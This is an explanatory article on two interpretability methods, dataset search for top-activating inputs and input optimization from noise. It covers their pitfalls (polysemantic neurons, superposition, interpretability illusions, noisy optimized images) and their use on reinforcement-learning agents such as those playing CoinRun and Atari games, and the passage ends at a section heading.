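# Dataset search and input optimization: two ways to find out what a neuron encodes, and how they fare in reinforcement-learning networks

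## What does it mean to say that a neuron encodes something?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of the thing in it, through many small calculations. Each unit that performs one of these calculations is a neuron. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the calculations by adjusting millions of numbers until the outputs are right, so the people who built a network usually can't say what a given neuron does. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to find out.

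Two of the oldest methods for interpreting neural networks start from a single neuron. Dataset search runs a large collection of real inputs through the network and keeps the ones that produce the neuron's strongest responses. Input optimization changes one input in small steps to increase the neuron's response. People look at the resulting inputs and conclude that the neuron "encodes" faces, curves, or the coin in a video game. The word "encodes" can refer to several claims, some much harder to establish than others.

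### A small network to explain from

*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) studies a network that is tiny by present standards. The network is nearly identical to AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier with about 60 million adjustable numbers. It sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection. Each input image is 227 by 227 pixels, with three colour values per pixel.

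A neuron in such a network takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds them up together with a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero if it is not:

$$a = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

The output *a* is the neuron's activation. It is a single number, and a neuron "fires" when that number is above zero.

In a convolutional layer, many neurons share one set of weights, called a filter, and each applies it at a different position in the image. The neurons that share a filter make up a channel. Conv5, the layer that Yosinski and colleagues show most often, has 256 channels, each a grid of 13 by 13 neurons. Since the grid keeps the layout of the image, a channel can be drawn as a small grey picture that is bright where the image matches the filter's pattern. Yosinski and colleagues did this live with a webcam. Channel 151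 responded wherever a face appeared, whether of a person, a cat or a lion, despite changes in scale, pose and lighting. ImageNet has no class for faces, so the network presumably learned to detect them because they help it identify other things in the image.

Each neuron in conv5 responds to only part of the photograph, though. This part, whose pixels can affect the neuron's activation, is called its receptive field. In the first layer the field is a small patch. A neuron in the next layer combines several neighbouring patches, so the field widens with depth. Two neurons at opposite corners of channel 151 therefore respond to the same kind of thing in different places, which is why people often say "neuron" when they mean the channel. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article that set out much of the modern practice of input optimization, distinguishes between looking for an input that activates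 a neuron at one position and looking for one that activates the entire channel.

### Three claims in one word

CoinRun is a video game in which the player runs and jumps towards a coin. If someone says that a neuron in a network trained to play it "encodes coins", they may mean that coins activate the neuron, that only coins activate it, or that the rest of the network uses its activation as a sign that a coin is there.

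Neuroscientists have the same trouble with brain cells, and Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, give the claims names that carry over well. A response is *sensitive* to a feature if it carries information about the feature, *specific* to it if the response varies, for the most part, only when the feature does, and *functional* if it makes the information available to whatever comes downstream. (They add a fourth property, *invariance*: a response that represents faces should stay the same when only the lighting changes.)

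They also put numbers on sensitivity and specificity. The entropy *H* of a variable measures how uncertain its value is, and the mutual information *I* of two variables measures how far knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other. With *s* for the feature and *r* for the response,

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{I(s;r)}{H(s)}, \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{I(s;r)}{H(r)}$$

An invented example shows how a neuron can have perfect sensitivity but imperfect specificity. Suppose that half of all game frames contain a coin, and that the neuron outputs 7 for each of them. Half of the remaining frames contain a saw, and the neuron outputs 3 for these and 0 for the rest. We can always determine from the activation whether a coin is present, so *I* and *H(s)* are both 1 bit and sensitivity is perfect. But the activation takes three values, with probabilities ½, ¼ and ¼, so *H(r)* is 1.5 bits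 and specificity is only two thirds. Someone who looked only at the strongest activations would see coins and never learn that the neuron also responds to saws.

Finding many frames with coins that activate the neuron isn't enough to show that coins activate it, because something else may appear along with the coin. Pohl and colleagues illustrate this with a brain response that seems to track the ripeness of apples. If the experimenter uses a variety whose apples are red when ripe and green when unripe, a response to colour will look like a response to ripeness. Using a variety that can be green when ripe lets the experimenter vary colour and ripeness separately. For the coin neuron, the equivalent is adding or removing the coin while keeping everything else in the frame the same.

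To show that only coins activate the neuron, one has to look for other things that do, including things that activate it weakly. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata et al., 2020) is probably the most thorough attempt to do this for a single neuron. The neuron is in InceptionV1, a later ImageNet classifier, and seems to respond to curves of one orientation. Many of the images that activate it most are pictures of clocks, so someone who looked only briefly at the top examples (the inputs that a dataset search ranks highest) might have called it a clock detector. Cammarata sorted more than 800 image patches by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and images with no curve, then compared his labels with the activations. Almost all the patches with high activations were curves, but those with lower activations were more mixed. When each level of activation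 was weighted by its contribution to the neuron's average output, curves and imperfect curves made up 55%. Cammarata and colleagues attributed the rest to labelling errors and misfires, and they did find faint curves in many of the patches he had marked as having none. Their explanation is plausible, but 45% is a lot to attribute to such errors. Curves are also a comparatively easy case. Cammarata and colleagues chose curve detectors partly because artificial curves are simple to draw and because these neurons are only a few layers from the input.

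The claim about use needs a different kind of evidence, because even a good collection of inputs doesn't show what happens after the neuron fires. Pohl and colleagues mention a brain area into which activity merely spills over from its neighbour. Such an area would track the feature but play no part in processing it. *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty* (2022) counts a response as functional only if it causes behaviour. In an artificial network, one can follow the weights forward. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues did this for the curve detectors in *Zoom In* (2020), and found that the later neurons that use them respond to circles, spirals and other shapes with curves. One can also silence the neuron and see what changes, which is called ablation and has its own difficulties.

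### Neurons with several meanings

Many neurons have more than one meaning. In InceptionV1, for example, neuron 4e:55 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues think it responds to these as separate things rather than to some subtle quality that cats and cars share, because optimized images for the neuron show recognisable whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car bonnets. They call such neurons polysemantic. A neuron that responds to dog heads turned left and to dog heads turned right is different, because its two facets (distinct kinds of input that activate it) share one subject.

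The leading explanation for why training would produce such neurons is superposition. A network has more features to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each feature over several neurons, and each neuron carries part of several features. Olah and colleagues describe a case where this seems to happen. One layer of InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars, with windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no such neuron, and the car signal goes to several neurons that otherwise mostly detect dogs. Later layers can still tell cars and dogs apart as long as the two seldom appear together. The geometry also helps, because a layer of *n* neurons has room for only *n* directions exactly at right angles, but for exponentially many that are nearly so. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, later built small networks in which the whole effect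 can be worked out.

If features are spread across neurons, we should look for them in directions. A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, treated as one neuron. Say neuron A outputs 5 for a dog and 5 for a car, while neuron B outputs 5 for a dog and 0 for a car. Neither is a car detector, but A minus B gives 0 for the dog and 5 for the car, and it is as easy to compute as A or B. Dataset search and input optimization both work unchanged on directions, since they only require a number to maximize.

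It is hard to choose which directions to study, because there are infinitely many. Single neurons do seem to be better candidates than random directions, which *Feature Visualization* reports often look meaningful, but less often than neurons do. Researchers now mostly let an algorithm choose. In sparse dictionary learning, a second, small network learns a long list of directions, such that a few of them at a time are enough to reconstruct the layer's activations. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this the most popular approach of its kind, but also spend several pages on its faults. When researchers replaced activations inside GPT-4 with a reconstruction from 16 million such directions, the model performed only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. Nobody yet knows the right units to read, so when a report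 says that a direction encodes coins, readers have to ask whether that direction is the right unit as well as whether it encodes coins.

### Two ways of searching

Since David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from the visual cortex around 1960, physiologists have searched for what drives a biological neuron by showing an animal one image after another and noting which made a cell fire. Xiao and Kreiman (2019), in *Gradient-Free Activation Maximization for Identifying Effective Stimuli*, say that the traditional search relied on "insights from previous studies, intuition, and luck". A typical recording lasts long enough to show only between 100 and 10,000 pictures, and the cell's preferred stimulus may well not be among them.

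Dataset search is the same experiment without the time limit. Researchers run every image in a collection through the network, record the neuron's activation for each, sort the images by activation, and look at the top of the list. For a neuron in a convolutional layer, they usually crop each image to the neuron's receptive field, since nothing outside it can affect the activation. The results are real inputs, and the sorted list also includes images that activate the neuron moderately or weakly.

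Input optimization has no counterpart in the older physiology, because it relies on knowing every weight. From the weights one can compute the gradient, which gives, for each pixel, how much the activation would rise if that pixel's value rose slightly. One then shifts all the pixels a small step in the direction of the gradient and repeats:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial x}$$

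Here *x* is the image, *a* the activation and *η* the step size. The starting image is usually random noise. Most versions also include a regularizer, a penalty or restriction that keeps the image from turning into meaningless texture. The gradient isn't available for brains, so Xiao and Kreiman use a program that proposes 20 images, keeps and recombines those that produce the highest activations, and repeats this for hundreds of generations. They tested it on artificial neurons, where the result can be checked against an exhaustive search. For one neuron in the output layer of a close relative of AlexNet, the highest activation from any of 1,431,167 ImageNet pictures was 40.55, while the evolved image produced 72.42. An image that produces a higher activation than any real one may also be off-distribution, meaning unlike anything the network was trained on.

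In 2015, Yosinski and colleagues divided earlier work on single neurons into dataset-centric approaches, which need the trained network and data to run through it, and network-centric approaches, which need only the network. Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor (2016) brought this division into reinforcement learning in *Graying the black box*, and the survey *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) still used it to organize its chapter on visualization. The division is useful, but the categories overlap. *Feature Visualization* puts both methods on a single scale, with unrestrained optimization at one end, dataset search at the other, and increasingly strong regularizers in between. Optimization can also start from an image in the dataset.

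### Networks that learn by reinforcement

Everything so far concerned networks that learn from photographs with labels. In reinforcement learning there are no labels. At each time step *t* the network receives an observation, for instance a frame of a video game; it selects an action, such as "jump"; and the game returns a reward, which is often zero, along with the next observation. The network together with the behaviour it produces is an agent. Training aims to make the total reward large, with later rewards counting for less:

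$$R_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor *γ* lies between 0 and 1. At 0.99, a reward of 10 that is twenty steps away is worth about 8.2 now.

Zahavy and colleagues studied deep Q-networks, which learned to play Atari games from the screen. Such a network estimates *R* for each possible action, and the agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. Many later networks, including the CoinRun one, have two kinds of output instead: a policy, which gives each action a probability, and a value function, which estimates the reward still to come from the present position. Training makes an action more probable when it brought more reward than the value function had estimated, and less probable when it brought less. It also corrects the value function's estimates. No one tells the network what a coin is, so if a neuron comes to respond to coins, it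 does so because detecting them helped the network predict reward or choose an action, much as detecting faces helped Yosinski's network classify photographs.

Dataset search is awkward to apply to a reinforcement-learning agent because the agent's observations depend on where it goes, whereas ImageNet existed before the network did. In the Atari game Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, shoots enemies and rescues divers. The agent that Zahavy and colleagues examined never explored the bottom of the screen and never collected more than two divers. A search through its recorded play therefore can't find a frame with three collected divers, even if a neuron would respond strongly to one. A better or worse player, or the same agent a week earlier in training, would produce a different record.

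The record is also narrow, because one game draws the same few objects over and over, often in the same arrangements. The problem with the red apples therefore comes up constantly. If a coin always stands next to a wall, we can't tell from the frames alone which of the two a neuron responds to. Consecutive frames are also nearly identical, so the nine strongest activations in a recording may all come from the same third of a second. Anyone who wants nine different examples has to make the search pick frames that are further apart.

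Small details can also matter more than they do in photographs. In Seaquest, a few pixels show whether the submarine has a diver on board. Surfacing refills the air if there is a diver, but otherwise the player loses a life. The best actions in two frames can therefore be opposite even when the frames look the same to a casual viewer, and a person may see nothing in particular in the top examples of a neuron that distinguishes them.

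## What does searching a dataset for the strongest activations show, and what does it hide?

Two papers from November 2013 used dataset search in the form that is still common. In *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) described a program that draws boxes around the cars, dogs and people in a photograph. To find out what its network had learned, they treated each neuron as a separate object detector.

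### The procedure, step by step

Girshick and colleagues began with photographs that the network had not trained on. A separate program marked about 2,000 regions per photograph that might contain an object. The researchers collected about 10 million such regions and stretched each to 227 by 227 pixels, the network's input size.

They then ran the regions through the network and recorded the activations in a layer called pool5, which keeps only the highest value in each small neighbourhood of conv5's output. Pool5 has 9,216 neurons, in 256 channels of 6 by 6. One pass through the network gives the activations of all of them, so searching the dataset for every neuron takes little more computation than searching it for one.

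Next they sorted the regions by activation. The regions overlap heavily, so a single dog's face could fill the top of the list in slightly different crops. To prevent this, they went down the list and dropped regions that overlapped too much with one ranked higher, a step known as non-maximum suppression. Their detector measures the overlap of two regions *A* and *B* as the area they share divided by the area they cover together:

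$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two squares of 100 by 100 pixels, one shifted sideways by 50 pixels, share 5,000 pixels and together cover 15,000, so their overlap is one third.

They marked the neuron's receptive field on the remaining regions. In pool5 the field is 195 by 195 pixels, which covers almost the whole picture for a neuron near the middle of the grid, so cropping to it rules out very little.

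Finally, they displayed the top 16 regions for each neuron and described what they saw. One neuron responded to people, another to text, and another to red blobs. For a fourth, the top regions were a mixture of dog faces and arrays of dots. This neuron illustrates why Girshick and colleagues had decided not to average the regions into one picture, since the average of a face and a dot pattern would look like neither.

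Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, showed the image patches that produced each channel's nine strongest activations. To help with labelling, they also kept one activation, set the rest of the layer to zero, and projected it back to pixels by running the network's operations in reverse. The result resembles a faded piece of the original photograph in which the parts that contributed most to the activation stand out. For one channel in layer 5, the nine patches seemed to have little in common, but the projections picked out the grass in the background. Someone who saw only the patches would probably have looked at the objects in the foreground and missed the grass. More generally, Cadena (2018) says in *Diverse feature visualizations* that top patches sometimes hint at what a neuron responds to, but their common features can be hard to identify.

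### Which data, and how much

A search can only return what is in the dataset. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* maps a classifier's activations on a million ImageNet pictures, and warns that the map contains only the activations that occur in that sample.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) gives an idea of how much a search can miss. It studied dictionaries of directions inside language models, including one with 131,000 directions for a layer of Gemma 2 9b, and searched 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. When the text was cut into passages of 256 tokens, 15% of the directions in such a dictionary never activated, on average, and 30% activated no more than 200 times. With passages of 1,024 tokens, the length used in training the dictionary, only 5% never activated. With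 256-token passages from a collection closer to the training data, the figure was 1%. So a direction that seems dead may still activate on text that the researcher didn't include.

The displayed excerpt can also be too short to show what caused the activation. Language models have no small receptive field to crop to, because a word hundreds of tokens back can affect the activation. Paulo and colleagues displayed excerpts of 32 tokens and expected their descriptions to be poor for any direction that depends on longer context.

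A single input can also take up many places on the list. A photograph of a brick wall might activate most of the 169 neurons in a conv5 channel that responds to texture, so if we rank all the activations together, that one photograph could fill the display. *NeuronEye* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by combining a neuron's activations within each image, choosing the images with the highest totals, and then locating the strongest patches in them. Another option is to rank each position separately and keep the top few examples from each. This helps when a feature usually appears in a particular place, as sky does at the top of a photograph, because a ranking of the whole channel might return only examples from the position where the pattern is strongest.

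A single example is clearly too few. Zeiler and Fergus followed the strongest activation of each channel through training, and the picture jumped suddenly whenever a different image took first place. Sources differ on how many examples are enough. *Circuit Insights* (2025) cites earlier work in which going beyond five to ten top examples brought little improvement. Paulo and colleagues used 40 and found that more examples slightly improved their descriptions. The choice of quality measure matters more than this difference in number.

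### What the method has in its favour

Every top example is a photograph or text that somebody made, and the neuron did respond to it. The search adds no texture or colour of its own. It also needs no gradient, only a way to feed inputs to the network and read the activations, so it works even for text, where changing an input by a tiny step has no obvious meaning.

Real examples also help correct wrong guesses. *Feature Visualization* describes a neuron in InceptionV1 whose optimized image has eyes and downward curves, which might suggest that it detects the tops of dogs' heads. Further optimized images suggested fur instead, and the dataset examples supported this. They included one that people would be unlikely to predict, a spoon whose colour and texture were close enough to dog fur to activate the neuron.

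### The lawn mower on the grass

The best-known objection comes from Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*. If a picture of a lawn mower on grass strongly activates a neuron, we can't tell from the picture whether the neuron responds to the mower, to the grass or only to the two together. More pictures of lawn mowers don't help, because lawn mowers are nearly always on grass.

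A search can separate two features only to the extent that they appear separately in the dataset. A large dataset will contain plenty of grass without mowers, in pictures of football pitches and pastures. If these pictures barely activate the neuron, grass alone isn't enough to activate it strongly. But the dataset probably lacks pictures of a mower on a concrete floor, and without them we can't tell whether the neuron responds to "mower" or "mower on grass". The channel that responded to background grass in Zeiler and Fergus's network was easier to interpret, because the objects in front of the grass varied from patch to patch.

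Nguyen and colleagues add that even a dataset very similar to the training data will lack many informative images, because there are so many possible images. An image of 227 by 227 pixels with three colour values per pixel contains 154,587 numbers. If each can take 256 values, the number of possible images has more than 372,000 digits. Nearly all of these images are noise, but a great many are sensible pictures that nobody has taken. The person searching may also lack the right dataset, since the people who release a network don't always say what they trained it on.

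One remedy is to edit the real images. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across photographs and recorded how a channel's activity changed. It dropped sharply when the square covered the part that stood out in their projection, which is decent evidence that the projection showed what caused the activity. Nguyen and colleagues describe a later version, in which a small patch was moved over each top image in closely spaced steps. Researchers cropped out the regions where the patch lowered the activation and showed people only those crops to label. In the mower example, one would cover the grass. But a picture with a grey square in it is no longer quite a real input, so the method loses a little of the advantage of searching real data.

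They address this by making an image from scratch. If the image optimized for the lawn-mower neuron contains grass, they argue, we can be more confident that the neuron responds to grass.

### Different datasets, different meanings

A careful person can spot the mower problem by noticing the grass in the top examples. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues described a failure that is much harder to notice, which they called an "interpretability illusion". They studied BERT, a language model that turns text into long lists of numbers for other programs to use. The sentences that activated a neuron most seemed to share one simple theme, but the top sentences from a different collection of text suggested a different theme for the same neuron. The neuron encoded something more complicated than either theme. They found the same problem with directions.

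They traced the illusion partly to the geometry of the space in which BERT represents text, and partly to the collections, each of which covers only a small part of the range of sentences possible in English. To see how the second cause can work, suppose that a neuron outputs 5 for football results, 4 for medical questions and 3 for recipes. The top ten sentences would all be medical questions in a collection of medical questions and recipes, but all football results in a collection of football results and recipes. Each list is consistent, so a person who saw only one would have no reason to doubt the label it suggested.

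People mainly go by consistency when they decide that a neuron has a clear meaning. If Bolukbasi and colleagues are right, some of that consistency comes from the dataset. They advised testing any hypothesis about a neuron on several datasets.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) replies that the neurons it studies, which each promote one particular next word, should behave more consistently than neurons in general. Its text comes from the Pile, a mixture of many smaller collections, and each neuron's top examples came from at least two of them. The paper concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest activations in only one kind of text. In the example above, a single ranking of both collections would contain only football results. Searching the collections separately and comparing the two lists would reveal the problem.

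Paulo and colleagues found that searching other data instead of the dictionary's training data made little difference to the quality of their descriptions. This is mildly reassuring, but they mostly studied dictionary directions, which are supposed to have fewer meanings than neurons do. Two datasets could also give descriptions that score equally well but disagree with each other.

### Are the strongest activations typical?

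All these searches show only a neuron's strongest activations. Most of its activations are weaker, and later layers receive those too.

The largest early test of top examples was OpenAI's *language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), in which GPT-4 wrote an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older and smaller model. GPT-4 based each explanation on the five text excerpts that activated the neuron most, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reused the data. GPT-4 then used only the explanation to predict the neuron's activation at each token of other excerpts. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations, so 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. The average was 0.15, and only about 1,000 neurons, or 0.3%, scored above 0.8. Even for these, OpenAI claims only that the explanation accounts for most of the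 neuron's "top-activating behavior".

Adding excerpts with lower activations made the scores worse, which seems to favor showing only the top ones. Similarly, in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025), explanations written from five of a neuron's top 20 examples scored higher than explanations written from five examples chosen at random out of 23,000. The scores were 0.240 against 0.149 for neurons that respond to text, and 0.160 against 0.140 for neurons that respond to images. But both kinds of explanation were tested on five other examples from the same top 20. This test should favor explanations written from top examples, and it doesn't show how well they would do on the rest of the data.

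Paulo and colleagues tested descriptions across the full range of activation strengths. They sorted the examples that activated a direction by strength, divided them into ten equal groups, and took ten examples from each. They added 100 examples that didn't activate it, then had a language model sort the activating from the non-activating ones using only the description. They did this for more than 500 directions and compared descriptions written from examples chosen in three ways: only from the top, at random from all activating examples, or evenly from the ten groups.

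On average, descriptions written from the top examples did worst. They were better than the others at ruling out text that didn't activate the direction, but they missed more of the text that did, especially where the activations were weak. The other two ways of sampling gave very similar scores, but a description that has to cover all their examples can become too broad to be informative. For the coin neuron that also responds weakly to saws, examples from the whole range could easily lead to the description "objects in the game".

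I think this evidence makes a strong but incomplete case for sampling across the neuron's activation range. Descriptions based on a wide sample hold for more of what the neuron does, while the strongest activations still show what it responds to most. Showing both sets of examples, with their activations alongside, takes almost no extra work.

Checking descriptions over the whole range costs more, at least with human raters, because most inputs chosen at random don't activate the neuron at all. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reduces the cost by importance sampling. Instead of drawing inputs *x* with their ordinary probability *p*, one draws the informative ones more often, with probability *q*, and corrects for this when averaging whatever quantity *f* one wants to measure:

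$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[f(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,f(x)\right]$$

An input that is ten times as likely to be drawn counts for a tenth as much. Sampling this way cut the labelling about thirtyfold, and a better way of combining the raters' answers cut it about fivefold again. Together they reduced the study's estimated cost from $108,000 to $720. The study compared five methods for explaining neurons, and the one from *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), which tries to explain the entire range of activations, clearly performed best. Another reason to explain the entire range, according to that paper, is that other researchers had shown explanations based only on the highest activations to be easy to manipulate.

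### How researchers choose examples now

Top examples remain common in work from 2025 and 2026, usually with some safeguard. One of the comparison methods in *Circuit Insights* stores the 1,000 strongest activations of each direction and draws 15 from them at random. This gives more variety than the top 15 would, but if a direction activates millions of times, the top 1,000 are still extreme cases.

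*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) addresses a different weakness. Every ranking has top examples, even if the neuron has no clear preference, and people easily find a theme in any nine pictures. So the paper also compares each activation with the neuron's median and discards top examples that don't stand out enough from it. Thresholds from 4 to 12 gave nearly the same results on a standard ImageNet classifier. Before looking at any examples, Yan and colleagues discard neurons that activate on too few different images.

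In many of these projects a language model writes the label. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives the model up to five top examples, with duplicates removed across three datasets, and asks for one short, specific sentence, without hedging, on what activates the neuron. For a neuron with several meanings, this almost guarantees a wrong or incomplete label. The paper checks each label against further examples that activate the neuron and random ones that don't. But random examples are easy to reject, so a label could pass by distinguishing a coin from empty sky even if it couldn't distinguish a coin from a saw. Paulo and colleagues say their own tests also need a better choice of non-activating examples.

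## What does optimizing an input from noise add, and why does it so often mislead?

A dataset search can't settle what the lawn-mower neuron responds to if nobody has photographed a mower on a concrete floor. Input optimization doesn't need the photograph, since it can in principle produce any image. That freedom also causes most of its problems, because nearly all possible images are unlike anything in the network's training data and mean nothing to a person.

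### The objective and the step

Researchers usually write the problem as

$$x^* = \arg\max_x\,\big[a(x) - \lambda R(x)\big]$$

Here *a(x)* is the neuron's activation for the image *x*, and "arg max" means the image that maximizes the expression in brackets. *R(x)* is the regularizer, a number that is high for images that look wrong in some chosen way, and *λ* sets how much *R* counts. Suppose a noisy image has an activation of 60 and an *R* of 50, while a smooth image has an activation of 40 and an *R* of 10. The noisy image scores higher when *λ* is 0.1, by 55 to 39, but the smooth image scores higher when *λ* is 1, by 30 to 10.

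Nobody can try every image, so the program climbs towards a high score in small steps:

$$x \leftarrow \text{clip}\!\left(x + \eta\left[\frac{\partial a}{\partial x} - \lambda\frac{\partial R}{\partial x}\right]\right)$$

The first fraction is the gradient of the activation, and the second is the gradient of the regularizer, both with respect to the pixels. Subtracting the second from the first gives the change to each pixel that improves the score, and *η* is again the step size. If a step would raise a pixel from 250 to 258, clipping sets it to 255, the maximum pixel value.

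The optimization changes the image while the network's weights stay fixed. It ends at a local peak, where no small change to the image increases the neuron's activation, although a very different image might produce a higher one. In *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) trace this method, called activation maximization, to 2009 work by Erhan, Bengio and colleagues.

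### Why plain ascent ends in noise

Without a regularizer, optimization produces pictures that people can't interpret. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune show one optimized for the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. The network classifies it as a bell pepper, but a person sees only high-frequency noise, in which neighbouring pixels differ sharply and form no shapes.

Part of the explanation is the number of pixels. Imagine a neuron that multiplies each of the 154,587 values in an image by either 0.001 or −0.001 and adds up the results. If we raise every value with a positive weight by 1 and lower every other value by 1, each change adds only 0.001 and the image looks the same to us, but the total rises by about 155. Unlike noise, a drawing of a pepper requires thousands of pixels to change in a coordinated way. The same kind of ascent can turn a photograph of a school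 bus into an image that still looks like the bus but that the network labels "ostrich".

The structure of the network makes this worse. Many layers apply their filters only at every second position, or keep only the highest value in each neighbourhood. Some pixels therefore affect more calculations than their neighbours, which leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. *Feature Visualization* describes this as an important part of the cause, but says that nobody fully understands the noise.

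### Keeping the noise out

The simplest remedy is to blur the image slightly before each step:

$$x \leftarrow r(x) + \eta\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial x}$$

where *r* is the blur. A single bright pixel fades into its surroundings, while a broad bright patch hardly changes, so shapes accumulate over many steps and noise doesn't. One can also penalize total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. A strip with the values 10, 200, 10, 200 has a total variation of 570, and one with 10, 10, 200, 200 has 190. Unfortunately both remedies also discourage sharp edges, which a neuron may well respond to.

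Random shifts work differently, by disrupting patterns that depend on exact alignment with the network's filters. At each of 2,560 steps, *Feature Visualization* moves the image by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to five degrees and moves it again. A checkerboard that fits the filters exactly no longer fits after a shift of one pixel, so each step tends to undo the previous step's gain, whereas an eye is still an eye after the shift.

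A third remedy is to optimize the waves that make up an image rather than its pixels. Any image is a sum of waves, with broad waves for gradual changes in brightness and fine ones for detail, and the Fourier transform converts between pixels and waves. In photographs the broad waves are much stronger, and *Feature Visualization* scales the waves so that each optimization step changes the broad ones more. The local maxima stay the same, but the optimization takes a different path and may reach a different one.

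These remedies work less well on newer networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, applied the Fourier recipe to a vision transformer, a type of image network that became common after 2020 and doesn't rely on convolutional layers. The resulting images had far more energy in the fine waves than photographs do. Their own method, MACO, uses the fact that each wave has a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its crests fall). People recognize objects mainly by phase. MACO therefore fixes every magnitude *r* at its average over a set of photographs and optimizes only the phases *φ*:

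$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\!\left(r\,e^{i\varphi}\right)$$

where $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns waves back into pixels. The fine waves can't grow, so noise can't take over, and there is no *λ* to tune.

Fel and colleagues made images for 500 ImageNet classes and tested them on other classifiers. Among the images made for one network, VGG16 recognized the intended class in 90% of those made with MACO and 20% of those made with the older, widely used Fourier recipe. They also tested 174 people, who saw two copies of a photograph with different parts covered and guessed which copy activated an output neuron more. People who had seen MACO images for the neuron guessed better than those who had seen images from the older recipe, which gave no significant advantage over seeing no images.

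### Learning from real images

A stronger regularizer is a second network that has learned to draw. Nguyen and colleagues used a generator that turns a code of 4,096 numbers into an image resembling an ImageNet photograph. They searched for the code *y* whose image activates the neuron most:

$$y^* = \arg\max_y\,\big[a(G(y)) - \lambda\lVert y\rVert\big]$$

*G* is the generator, and the last term penalizes extreme codes. The gradient passes back through both networks, but only the code changes. Changing one number in the code alters many pixels together, perhaps lengthening a wing, so the optimization can't produce most noise patterns, and the images look almost real.

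The generator might draw an entire bird for a neuron that responds only to beaks. To test for this, Nguyen and colleagues trained three networks on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 altered ones. For the altered classes, they cut the photographs into quarters and shuffled them, swapped the colour channels, or blurred the pictures. Although the generator had learned only from normal photographs, its images for the altered classes came out cut up, in the wrong colours or blurred, as they should.

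This is good evidence that the generator doesn't impose whole objects and natural colours on everything, but weaker evidence that it doesn't make smaller additions. Grass in an image optimized for the lawn-mower neuron shows that the neuron responds to grass only if the generator could just as easily have produced the mower without grass, and the generator was trained on photographs in which mowers stand on grass. The researchers also chose their settings for image quality, after finding no correlation between how strongly an image activated a neuron and how recognizable the image was.

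Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, optimize an image so that its activations in several layers have a similar distribution to those of real reference images, instead of maximizing the target neuron's activation. For each channel, they sort the activations from the reference and new images and penalize the differences rank by rank. If the reference gives 0, 0, 1 and 6 at four positions and the new image gives 5, 6, 6 and 6, the penalty is large because the new image has too many high values, as happens when an image is tiled with copies of the same eye. The method also weights each activation by its relevance to the target neuron, so that the picture for a beak neuron doesn't include the grass behind a bird.

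The comparison used CLIP, a separate network that matches pictures with text. On images made for the classes of ResNet50, a widely used classifier, CLIP chose the right class for 67% of VITAL's images and 13% of MACO's, compared with 69% for real photographs. Participants in a 58-person study also rated VITAL's images higher. MACO does much worse here than in its inventors' tests, which used different networks and different judges, so I wouldn't rely on the exact size of the gap. For a neuron inside the network, VITAL's reference images are the top patches from a dataset search, so its pictures depend on the dataset, which optimization was supposed to avoid.

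The choice of what to optimize for can matter as much as the regularizer. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, used MACO to draw the features behind a classifier's predictions and checked whether the pictures preserved them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the pictures scored 0.92 for neurons in ResNet-50 but 0.11 for neurons in a vision transformer. When they optimized pictures for directions from a sparse dictionary in the transformer instead, the score rose to 0.99. A bad picture may mean the neuron was the wrong unit to study.

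### What optimization adds

Ascent changes a pixel because the change raises the score. This is an advantage over dataset search, where a feature can appear in every top example without affecting the neuron. Regularizers weaken this advantage, because part of the score then depends on how natural the image looks, but they don't remove it.

Optimization also reveals things that researchers wouldn't think to look for from searching a dataset. Nguyen and colleagues optimized whole videos for a network that classifies human activities. The frames didn't follow smoothly from one another, which suggested that the network ignored their order. They confirmed this by shuffling the frames of a real video, which hardly changed its classification.

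Optimization can also target a combination of neurons. *Feature Visualization* combines a neuron that responds to black and white with one that responds to mosaics by adding them, and the image optimized for the resulting direction is a black-and-white mosaic.

### What a single picture hides

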